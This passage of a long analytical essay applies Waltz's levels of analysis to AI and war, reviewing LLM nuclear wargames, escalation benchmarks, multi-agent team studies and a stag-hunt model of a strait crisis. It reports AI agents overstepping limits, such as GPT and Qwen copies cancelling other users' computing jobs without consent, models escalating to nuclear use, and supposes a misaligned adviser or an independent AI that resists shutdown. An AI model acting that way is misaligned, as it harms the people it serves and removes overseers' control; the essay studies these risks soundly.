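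Payne also added accidents to the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even just an announcement, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with an option up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew that the change was accidental.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Gemini did roughly what it had announced only half the time, while the other two did so nearly three-quarters of the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when it chose a more serious action, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

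The figures for nuclear use are weak evidence for these apparent differences in temperament. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so Claude's 86 per cent is 12 out of 14 and GPT-5.2's 64 per cent is 9 out of 14. If the two models were equally ready to use nuclear weapons, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The models also played different mixes of scenarios, and the scenario made a very large difference to GPT-5.2's behaviour.

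### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and whichever side then held more territory won. (Either side could win earlier by gaining enough territory.)

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. A difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in fifty. Its median peak escalation score rose from 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is above the score for threatening cities. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline.

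GPT-5.2's opponents failed to predict the change. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a large lead with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities with nuclear attack and won outright.

The average score of each model's actions shows how the model and the deadline worked together.

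| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude raises the average by 109 points when there is no deadline and lowers it by 2 when there is one. Adding a deadline raises GPT-5.2's average by 122 points and Claude's by 11, and lowers Gemini's by 3. A researcher who ran only open-ended crises would conclude that the model matters a great deal, while one who ran only crises with deadlines would find the three models behaving much alike and might attribute their behaviour to the situation.

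The deadline is not a third-image cause by the test set out above, because it did not change every model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 holds back while it has time and escalates when it is about to lose, so its disposition is conditional rather than simply peaceful. Payne suspects that safety training produced this pattern by raising the model's threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out. He can't confirm this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

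Payne also couldn't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story. The open-ended games concerned nervous allies and rising powers, while the games with deadlines included one in which the enemy seemed about to launch a nuclear attack and another in which it was plotting to overthrow the government. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to those dangers rather than to the deadline. Payne replies that the models behaved consistently across scenarios. He also reports that in earlier rounds of the story about an imminent attack, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even though it had been told that survival depended on striking first. This closer comparison suggests that the deadline made the difference, but it rests on very few games.

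GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a series of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 therefore looks like the most dangerous of the three models by number of wars, although Gemini ranks first when only deliberate choices are counted. Still, the accident could start a war only because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far.

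Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

Models from three companies all behaved this way, either because the situation pushed them to or because they shared a disposition. A shared disposition is possible because all three were probably trained on the same Cold War strategists. But the situation also discouraged concessions. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory from the other, and several of the briefings warned that backing down would be a disaster.

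### Larger tests with simpler questions

Benchmarks replace the long game with a single question that researchers can ask thousands of times. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two precursors from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames among invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a clash between the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The models' answers also shifted when details of the scenario changed, so even the early results suggested that both the model and the situation affect behaviour.

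Jensen and colleagues asked eight newer models 9,514 questions, five times each. The questions came from 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far to escalate in a crisis. Among the answers on escalation, the share recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both are Chinese models, so the developer's country doesn't explain the gap. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended a strike less than 2 per cent of the time.

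The researchers then put different countries into the same crisis. Averaged over all the models, the nuclear share was 10 per cent when advising the United States and 31 per cent when advising North Korea. Stating that the country's survival was at stake and a nuclear strike was possible made less difference. It raised the share by 8 points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five.

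The country advised therefore mattered somewhat more than the model, and both mattered more than the wording. The crisis was the same for every country, but the country's effect is hard to assign to a single image. North Korea differs from the United States in its government and military doctrine, which belong to the second image, and in its relative power, which belongs to the third. The models did use such differences in their reasoning. In one sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues add that some of the variation may be good strategy rather than bias.

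Some of the variation comes from neither the model nor the situation. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and not on others. This gives a ministry a way to get the answer it wants. If a model recommends a nuclear option on one run in five, an official who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of hearing it. An official who asks five times has a

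1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

chance of hearing it at least once, and can show the minister only that answer.

A model's temperament should also carry over from one subject to another, but here it often didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using a nuclear weapon, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against a country acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time, so on that question a government's choice of model would make almost no difference.

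Much of the same team had found a similar pattern a year earlier. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models on 400 scenarios covering escalation, intervention in other countries, cooperation and alliances. The differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation.

The list of options also affected what models recommended. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between using force and not using it, it recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. When it could also recommend a threat, it usually did that instead. In a government, somebody writes that list, as Moltke's staff did before 1914. A model's apparent aggression may therefore partly reflect the habits of the office that consults it.

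### Sorting the circumstances

In *The Prompt War* (2025), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, separated the effects of model and situation more cleanly. He asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order an invasion. He varied seven circumstances, including the chance of a quick victory, public support at home and the expected number of deaths. Each could be high or low, which made 128 combinations, and he ran each one 100 times.

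He first tested GPT-4o-mini in five kinds of war. Strong public support raised its score by about 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points. The average score ranged from 10 to 84, depending on the combination of conditions.

He then tested four more models on one of the five wars, fought over a neighbour leaving a great power's sphere of influence. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in each model's scores that the seven circumstances account for.

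| Model | Average score | Explained by circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | 39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1 | 37% |

GPT-4o refused to invade almost regardless of what it was told, so the situation had little effect on its answer, but the situation explained most of GPT-4o-mini's answer. How much the situation matters therefore depends on the model, as the effect of Payne's deadlines did.

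Chupilkin stresses what the models had in common. Public support made all five keener to invade, and condemnation made all five more reluctant. That is the kind of regularity a situational explanation needs. But public support is a fact about a country's domestic politics, so the largest single effect in his main experiment favours the second image. The third image has a better claim to the odds of victory, which depend on relative power. It also has a claim to a closing window of opportunity, the circumstance most like the fear behind preventive war. The models disagreed about that one. A closing window raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 19 points and had no clear effect on GPT-4o-mini's. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also less willing to invade when victory was likely, which is odd enough to suggest that it had trouble with the scenario.)

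These comparisons cannot show whether the model or the situation matters more in general, because the answer depends on what the researcher chooses to compare. Chupilkin varied the odds of victory from 30 per cent or less to 70 per cent or more. If he had varied them only from 45 to 55 per cent, the situation would probably have looked unimportant. If he had left out GPT-4o, the models would have looked more alike. A defence ministry needs to know how much the models it might buy differ in the crises it could realistically face.

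### The same model, alone and in a team

A government is unlikely to rely on one copy of a model working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and, separately, a team of nine, all running on the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how many lives to risk to save money.

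One agent managed the team and divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the program the same model wrote alone. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The team members mostly did their own parts and left the whole program to somebody else. They were less likely than an agent working alone to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Those three failures statistically account for 84 per cent of the average gap. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's work.

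This is good evidence for the second image, since the researchers changed the organisation but kept the same model. An AI staff could fail in the same way if one agent assessed the enemy, another moved the ships and a third wrote the public statements, but none checked how their combined actions would look to the enemy's government.

But the harm done by the organisation also depended on the model and the task. When the agents had to build a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on this task. All five models were versions of Claude.

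Members of a team share a goal, unlike rival states. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and draw on the same limited resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each wanted computing jobs done overnight, and the shared budget was too small to run them all. When one copy of Claude Opus 5 acted for everybody, it achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate copy, the copies achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they could not.

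The test varied whether one agent could decide for all, while keeping the model, the jobs and the budget the same. The groups without such an agent were closer to Waltz's anarchy than anything in the crisis simulations. Adding a lead agent improved the results for groups of every size, even when the lead could only give advice. In a related test, programmers' agents competed to get their changes into a shared project before a deadline. Copies of Opus 5 did about as well without a lead as with one once they all knew which changes mattered most. They followed a common rule that nobody enforced, as Kant hoped republics would.

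The comparison with states has limits. Unlike Rousseau's hunter, these agents failed largely because they didn't act. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent did something in groups of 4, but only 10 per cent did in groups of 16. The agents also didn't have to fear, as states do, that another would destroy them. Behaviour still depended on the model. With no authority over any of the agents, GPT and Qwen cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so about once in two runs and Opus 5 never did.

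Copies of one model can also fail because they respond to the same information in the same way. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents chose between an option with room for six jobs and one with room for two. When they all saw the same record of success, they all chose the larger option in all 24 trials, leaving the smaller option's two places unused. Two governments that relied on the same AI adviser could make the same mistake at the same time for this reason.

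### Why a scenario's pressure is not Waltz's structure

Payne argues that his results count against Waltz. He points to a scenario in which two states compete while their allies watch. A game between Claude and Gemini lasted 16 turns and reached a nuclear threat against cities. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The briefing and the armed forces were the same in both games, so Payne concludes that the character of the players mattered more than the structure they faced.

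The comparison shows that the players mattered, but it isn't a fair test of Waltz, who never claimed that structure decides how a particular crisis ends. Structure in his sense was also nearly constant throughout the tournament, because every game had two great powers and no government above them. Differences between the games therefore can't show that structure had no effect.

The deadlines varied, but they are not structure in Waltz's sense either. In one scenario, mining permits expire on turn 15 and whichever side holds more territory gets the whole concession. That requires an authority that can award the concession and make both sides accept the result, and under anarchy there is no such authority. In another, the enemy is supporting a domestic opposition to bring down the government, so part of the danger lies inside the state. The scenario about an imminent attack fits the third image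 best, because each side fears that the other will strike first and nobody can protect it. Even there, three models under the same pressure acted differently. Gemini launched an all-out attack by turn 4, while Claude treated the intelligence as doubtful and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

Such games could test Waltz's view that two great powers tend to overreact, while several tend to miscalculate. Payne's models overreacted a great deal, with at least one side using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. But all the games had two players, so they can't show whether four or five would have been calmer. Payne leaves crises among several powers to future work.

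Payne also finds support for Waltz in his results. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and its rivals exploited it every time, much as a theory of self-help would predict. However, the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so he had built that lesson into the game. In a real crisis, a state that used a nuclear weapon might gain territory but lose its allies, its trade and several cities.

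### From a game to a real crisis

Payne's models played leaders who had no ministers who could resign, no generals who could object and no voters. In the terms used earlier, they acted as commanders, whereas the benchmarks test models as advisers. A model that recommends restraint on a multiple-choice question might behave differently if it were running the operation, just as Mythos 5's answers about its attack were a poor guide to its conduct.

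Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms-control answers, the models favoured conditional cooperation, which the original options had not allowed. Real crises often end in conditional agreements. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in return for a US promise not to invade the island and a secret understanding about US missiles in Turkey.

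There is also little to compare the models with. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether recommending a nuclear option 23 per cent of the time is high. Payne compares his models with the real record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But human players would also have less reason to hold back if they knew the cities were imaginary. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, though he allows that luck may partly explain the human record.

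Newer models have replaced the ones in his tournament, so its percentages are weak evidence about the models a government would buy today. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful, because every model faced the same artificial conditions. They also show how easily a ministry could choose badly. An official who watched only the open-ended games would have picked GPT-5.2 as the safest of the three models, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

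## How the choice of level changes predictions about the same crisis

A government's mistakes with AI can include choosing the wrong model, replacing too many soldiers with machines, letting an AI escape everyone's control, or learning too late that its missiles are no longer hidden. Any of these could turn the same crisis into a war, and a government that misjudged which one it faced would work on the wrong problem.

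### One crisis, four changes

In this invented crisis, two states, Home and Rival, are quarrelling over a strait. Each must decide overnight whether to hold its forces back or strike, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, they settle the quarrel and each gets a payoff of 4. A state that strikes alone gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If both strike, each gets 1. The payoffs have the same proportions as those in Goldstein's game of limited war, and the crisis has the same structure as Rousseau's stag hunt.

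Home's choice depends on *q*, its estimate of the chance that Rival will hold. Holding is worth 4*q*. Striking is worth

3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*,

so Home does better by holding if *q* is above 0.5. It starts with *q* at 0.7, which makes holding worth 2.8 and striking 2.4, and it holds.

Suppose that Rival's leader then starts to consult a hawkish AI. Without it, this leader would strike in three such crises out of ten, which is where Home's 0.7 came from. The AI recommends a strike nine times in ten. The leader follows it half the time and otherwise decides alone. The chance that Rival strikes becomes

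(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 60 per cent,

and *q* falls to 0.4. Holding is now worth 1.6 to Home and striking 1.8, so Home strikes. The first shot comes from the capital that has no hawkish machine in it.

In another version, Rival is as cautious as at the start, but Home has replaced much of its army with autonomous forces. Home loses fewer lives in a war, and its leader loses fewer votes. A lone strike is now worth 3.5 to Home, and a war in which both strike is worth 2. Striking is worth 2 + 1.5*q*, so Home holds only if *q* is above 0.8, and at 0.7 it strikes.

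An AI could also enter the quarrel as a third party, with weapons and computers that no government can take away. Home now gets 4 only if everybody holds. If Rival and the AI are each 70 per cent likely to hold, independently of each other, the chance that both do is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. Holding is then worth 1.96 and striking 1.98, so Home does slightly better by striking. The margin is tiny, and Home would hold if the AI were 72 per cent likely to do so. Whatever the margin, every extra party that might strike makes waiting riskier, as every extra hunter does in the stag hunt.

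Finally, AI may have made hidden missiles easier to find. A state that strikes alone can now destroy most of the missiles the other would have used to retaliate, so the payoff for striking alone rises to 3.8. Striking is then worth 1 + 2.8*q* to Home, which holds only if *q* is above 0.83. Home puts *q* at 0.7, so it strikes. Rival faces the same payoffs, so if it also thinks Home is 70 per cent likely to hold, it strikes too, and each gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held.

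| Where the AI belongs | Chance that others hold | Value of holding | Value of striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Individual (Rival's adviser) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Inside the state (Home's forces) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Unit (a third party) | 0.49 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Structure (exposed missiles) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.96 |

We can't tell from these numbers which placement matters most, because each change is just large enough to alter the decision. For instance, if Rival's leader followed the adviser less than a third of the time, *q* would stay above 0.5 and Home would hold.

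All four versions end with Home striking, so an analyst could predict the strike correctly for the wrong reason. Singer thought prediction demands less of a theory than explanation does. Anyone can predict that pressing the accelerator will speed up a slow car, but explaining why takes some knowledge of engines.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations disagree about what would happen if something else changed.

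| Where the AI belongs | Prediction | Remedy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The danger changes when Rival changes its model | Retrain the adviser or rely on it less | A new model makes no difference in the same crisis |
| Inside the state | Home is readier to strike than similar states, whoever the rival is | Make the leader answer to others for a strike | Similar states without autonomous forces strike just as often |
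| Unit | Home and Rival go back to holding if the AI is out of the quarrel | Bargain with the AI or take away its resources | A government shuts the AI down and it can't resist |
| Structure | Every state with exposed missiles is quicker to strike | Hide the missiles better or limit tracking | States with well-hidden missiles become just as quick to strike |

If the adviser is the problem, Rival could retrain it to recommend strikes less than 70 per cent of the time. Because *q* is Home's estimate, this would bring it back above 0.5 only if Home knew about the change and believed it. Otherwise Home would still strike, so Rival has to let Home check. This explanation is the easiest to test in simulations, though in Payne's tournament the effect of swapping models depended on the scenario.

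If Home's automated army is the cause, inspecting Rival's adviser helps less. The leader's payoff is 0.25 higher from striking than from holding, so a law would have to penalise the leader by more than that for an unauthorised strike, perhaps through the risk of losing office. If this explanation is right, Home will also be too ready to strike in its next quarrel, with a different neighbour.

The third-party explanation is the easiest to refute. If a government can switch off an AI as easily as AISI stopped its agents, the AI may still be dangerous, but Home doesn't need to bargain with it.

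If exposed missiles are the cause, the two governments need to undo only part of the effect of AI tracking. With *q* at 0.7, Home holds once the payoff from a lone strike falls below about 3.57. Decoys and an agreement to keep tracking ships out of certain waters might together lower it that far. But Rival's exposed missiles are an advantage to Home as well as a danger, and Home's admirals may not want to give up that advantage.

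### When causes combine

Suppose the missiles stay exposed but *q* rises to 0.9, perhaps because Rival has let Home's engineers test its adviser. Holding is then worth 3.6 and striking 3.52, so Home holds. A remedy aimed at individual decision-makers has offset a danger that came from the structure of the situation.

This works only while a lone strike is worth less than peace. If better tracking raised the value of a lone strike to 4.2, Home would gain by striking even if it were certain that Rival would hold, so trust would not help. The structural explanation therefore covers both crises in which governments can reassure each other and crises in which they first have to change the payoffs.

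If Home automates its forces too, a lone strike is worth 3.8 and a war in which both sides strike is worth 2. Home then holds only if *q* is above about 0.91. At 0.9 it strikes, because the expected value of striking is 3.62 and that of holding is 3.6. Home would hold if either the exposed missiles or the autonomous forces were absent, so each is decisive by the test of whether Home would have struck without it.

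If *q* had been 0.7, the same inquiry would reach the opposite finding, even with the same weapons and payoffs. Home would strike with both changes in place or with either one alone, so neither would be decisive. Structure can therefore account for all of a war or none of it, depending on how much the two governments trusted each other at the time.

Real crises mix causes in the same way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, retell an episode from October 1962, when American warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and the heat inside was making sailors faint. Its crew didn't know whether a world war had already begun. It carried a nuclear torpedo, which the captain and the political officer could launch if both agreed, and both did.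 Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. (Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.)

Arkhipov's temperament belongs to Waltz's first image. The rule that let two officers at sea use a nuclear weapon belongs to the second, and the confrontation between two great powers with no authority above them belongs to the third. With a different officer aboard, a stricter rule or no blockade, events would have gone differently. Crediting Arkhipov is consistent with thinking the rule was bad.

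### What to call the strike

The level at which an analyst places the AI largely determines how an inquiry after the war will classify what happened. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes risks partly by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who sets the AI to do harm that its developer didn't intend. In misalignment, it is the AI, which knowingly causes such harm. A mistake has no adversary, because the AI didn't know what its actions would lead to. Structural harms have no single agent at fault.

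If the inquiry blames Rival's adviser, it still has to ask why the adviser was hawkish. The adviser may have mistaken a naval exercise for an invasion, which would be a mistake, or in everyday language an accident. Rival's ministry may have told it to be ruthless, against the developer's terms, which would be misuse. Or the adviser may have known that its developer wanted restraint and urged a strike anyway, which would be misalignment. The advice could be identical in all three cases.

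Home's autonomous army fits none of these labels well. The machines did what Home's leader told them, and their manufacturer had built them for war, so nobody used them against the developer's wishes. Most people would call their use aggression. A strike by the independent AI would count as misalignment in Google DeepMind's terms, but the government it hit would call it an attack and might well respond to it as one.

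The exposed missiles are a clear case of structural harm. Changing one leader's mind would not have prevented the war, because the other leader had made the same calculation. But this version of the war might never appear in a record of AI incidents, since people could have made every decision and fired every missile. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists almost exactly this danger among "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI".

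Researchers have classified the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it as an accident, in which a missing seal turned a routine launch into an explosion, although the seal was actually present and failed in the cold. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside list it as an organisational risk, and Barkett and colleagues treat it as the result of structural pressures. A reader using only the first label would want a better seal, while a reader using either of the others would look at NASA's managers and the pressures on them.

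The label given to a disaster also affects who gets blamed. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and is too easy on the people who built the system. Calling it misuse suggests a villain, he argued, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most of the danger comes from fairly ordinary people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considers the great majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) to be structural, like climate change.

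Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing for them. He thought the word "structural", not "accident", suggested that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. A leader who had just started a war would prefer a structural explanation of it, because that seems to blame no one in particular.

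Singer noticed a related bias in observers who concentrate on the differences between states. They tend to find the virtues in their own country and the vices in its adversary. Home's inquiry would probably blame Rival's reckless adviser, while Rival's would blame Home's robot army. Each might say that circumstances had forced its own side to strike. The two governments could then end up quarrelling over the choice of level too, which would be reason enough to have an inquiry that both trusted.

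Another AI researcher, Steven Byrnes, offered a case under Krueger's post that fits neither label. Two countries are at war, and the generals on each side tell a very capable AI to win, even if that means killing bystanders. Together the two AIs kill everybody. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because each AI was doing what its generals wanted, and he didn't think either side had to be a bad actor. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say anyone had intended that outcome, because intentions are incomplete descriptions of what people want.

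A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post set out the law's finer distinctions. A person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that it might follow, fail to foresee it when they should have, or have had no way of expecting it, and only the last is an accident. Rival's ministry was reckless if it knew that its adviser recommended strikes nine times in ten and used it anyway, and negligent if it never tested the adviser. This scale works well for judging people but is much less useful when the missiles are exposed, because both leaders may have reasoned carefully from facts that neither could change overnight.

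### Four causes that are not Waltz's levels

Hendrycks and his co-authors match each of their four sources of catastrophic risk with a type of cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for an AI race, accidental for organisational failures, and internal for rogue AIs, which people can no longer control. "Internal" here means inside the AI, whereas in Waltz's scheme it would mean inside the state.

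The race roughly matches the structural placement, although it includes races between companies that one government could stop. Organisational failure resembles Waltz's second image, but the second image is about states, and Hendrycks and colleagues mainly mean the organisations that build and deploy AI. Rogue AI covers both a misaligned adviser and an independent AI power, which call for very different responses from a foreign ministry.

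Malicious use has no counterpart among Waltz's levels, because he sorted causes by where they lie, not by whether anyone meant harm. A ruler who wants a war and a ruler who blunders into one both belong to the first image. The difference matters for prevention, since better information would help the blunderer avoid a war but might help the aggressor win one. Waltz's scheme therefore needs something like the distinction Hendrycks and colleagues draw.

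The risk categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues also have a gap. When Home strikes because its autonomous forces have lowered the losses it expects from war, nobody has lost control of a machine, no organisation has had an accident, and Home's leader need not be malicious, only less afraid of war than before. The AI race is the closest category, if Home automated to keep up with Rival. For a race, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Those measures might slow the automation, but once Home has its machines, a second-image analyst would ask whether the legislature still has to approve a war.

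### Whether anyone has to choose a level

Clarke and Whittlestone think much of the argument over categories rests on a misunderstanding. They see structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, so an event viewed structurally can also be an accident or a misuse. They describe Uber's fatal crash as partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, and partly the result of bad incentives.

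So nobody should ask what proportion of the risk from AI is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important structural causes are for one risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Home's combined crisis supports them, since the share due to exposed missiles fell from all to none when only *q* changed. In a later comment, Clarke even doubted that the abstraction was much use. Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in complicated combinations, and people should bear all three in mind.

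Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps structural risk as a category but divides it into three types. In the first, an existing pressure leads to a dangerous use of AI, as when a company releases an untested model to beat a competitor. In the second, the AI comes first and changes society, as social media algorithms may have changed politics. The third covers feedback loops. Kilian admits that sorting cases by which came first is something of a "chicken-and-egg problem".

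Home and Rival could easily get into such a loop. Home automates its army, and Rival sees that Home is readier to strike. Once Rival thinks Home is less than 50 per cent likely to hold, its best choice is to strike, even though nothing inside Rival has changed. So it may install an adviser that reacts quickly to warnings. Home learns of this, lowers *q* and automates further. A historian of the crisis could find documents to support blaming the adviser, the army or the rivalry.

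The political theorist Alexander Wendt raised a deeper objection to separating the levels. *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987) compares two theories that both claim to be structural. Waltz's theory starts with existing states and treats the system as a limit on what they can do. World-system theory, best known through the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, starts with the world economy and explains states as its products. Wendt argued that each theory takes for granted something it ought to explain, because actors and structures make each other. For example, nobody can be a landlord or a tenant without a system of property and rent, and that system lasts only as long as people go on letting and renting.

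Wendt borrowed his alternative from sociology's structuration theory, which holds that people act within rules and, by acting, maintain or change them. On this view, *q* sums up how the two states have treated each other over many years, so it belongs to neither Rival nor the international system alone. The adviser's hawkishness has a history too if its developers trained it on records of earlier rivalries, in which case some of the structure was already inside the individual before the crisis began.

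Wendt also noted that scholars can treat a state either as an actor or as a structure of authority within which officials act. A team of AI agents can be treated in the same two ways. The minister who reads the team's report sees a single adviser, while each agent in the team sees a set of rules and colleagues it must work with.

Two British scholars, Martin Hollis and Steve Smith, doubted that any of this defeats a theory like Waltz's. In *Structure and action* (1992) they wrote that a systemic theorist can agree that states have their own interests and identities, and need only add that the system has shaped them. A state that has had dangerous neighbours for a century will probably be suspicious, and its suspicion is then an effect of the system as well as a fact about the state.

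Wendt (1992), in *Levels of analysis vs. agents and structures*, objected that Hollis and Smith had reduced his problem to one about levels, and the two problems are different. The levels problem is to find where the main cause of something lies. Wendt was asking how actors and their surroundings come to be what they are, a question that also applies to a minister and a ministry.

Wendt's question is the better one for planning over twenty years, but it is of little use on the night of the crisis, because by then the payoffs are fixed and Home's leader can do almost nothing about *q*. Earlier decisions set these values, such as which model to buy, how much of an army to automate and whether to allow inspections. Most of those decisions were made in years without a crisis, by people who weren't thinking about a strait.

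### Ranking remedies

Governments can't pay for every remedy, so they have to prioritize some causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which experts usually answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Google DeepMind also sets priorities in its paper. It leaves aside mistakes, one of its four areas, because it expects ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them much less likely. It says of the four areas that "this is not a categorization" and expects many real cases to mix them.

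Such priorities depend on who sets them. An AI company can retrain a model but can't write a treaty, so it has good reason to work on the model. A legislature will look first at war powers, and diplomats at arms control. Each risks mistaking the cause it knows how to address for the main one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a similar pattern in whom policymakers consulted. Discussions of misuse drew on experts in technologies like biotechnology, and discussions of accidents drew on engineers, but hardly anyone asked historians or social scientists how a war can start without anybody wanting it.

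Clarke and Whittlestone's advice still requires ranking, because it involves comparing how much different measures would reduce a risk. But the items ranked are things somebody could do about one risk, rather than kinds of risk. That helps Home, because a government can sometimes choose a good remedy without knowing which explanation is right.

Suppose Home's government can't tell which of the four versions of the crisis it is in. Replacing Rival's adviser would solve the problem only if the adviser is the cause. A treaty that brought the payoff from a lone strike back to 3 would solve it only if exposed missiles are the cause. A law that reduced the Home leader's payoff from striking by 0.3 would lead Home to hold in all four versions, but it wouldn't bind Rival, which would still strike six times in ten in the version with the hawkish adviser.

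Mutual inspection that raised *q* to 0.9 would also lead Home to hold in all four. Even when the independent AI is involved, the chance that both others hold would be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. If Home's new estimate is accurate, Rival will hold nine times in ten. Inspection therefore looks like the best choice for a government that is unsure of the cause, provided Rival agrees to it.

Rival may well refuse. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of accepting inspection and a 50 per cent chance of accepting the tracking treaty, and Home has time to pursue only one. Inspection would work whatever the cause, so it succeeds with probability 0.3. The treaty would work only if exposed missiles are the cause, so if the chance of that is *p*, it succeeds with probability 0.5*p*. The treaty is the better choice if *p* is above 60 per cent. Home has to settle on a level only when it is choosing between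 a remedy that would work for any cause and one that Rival is more likely to accept but that would work for a single cause. Even then, with these odds, it needs to be only slightly more than 60 per cent sure.
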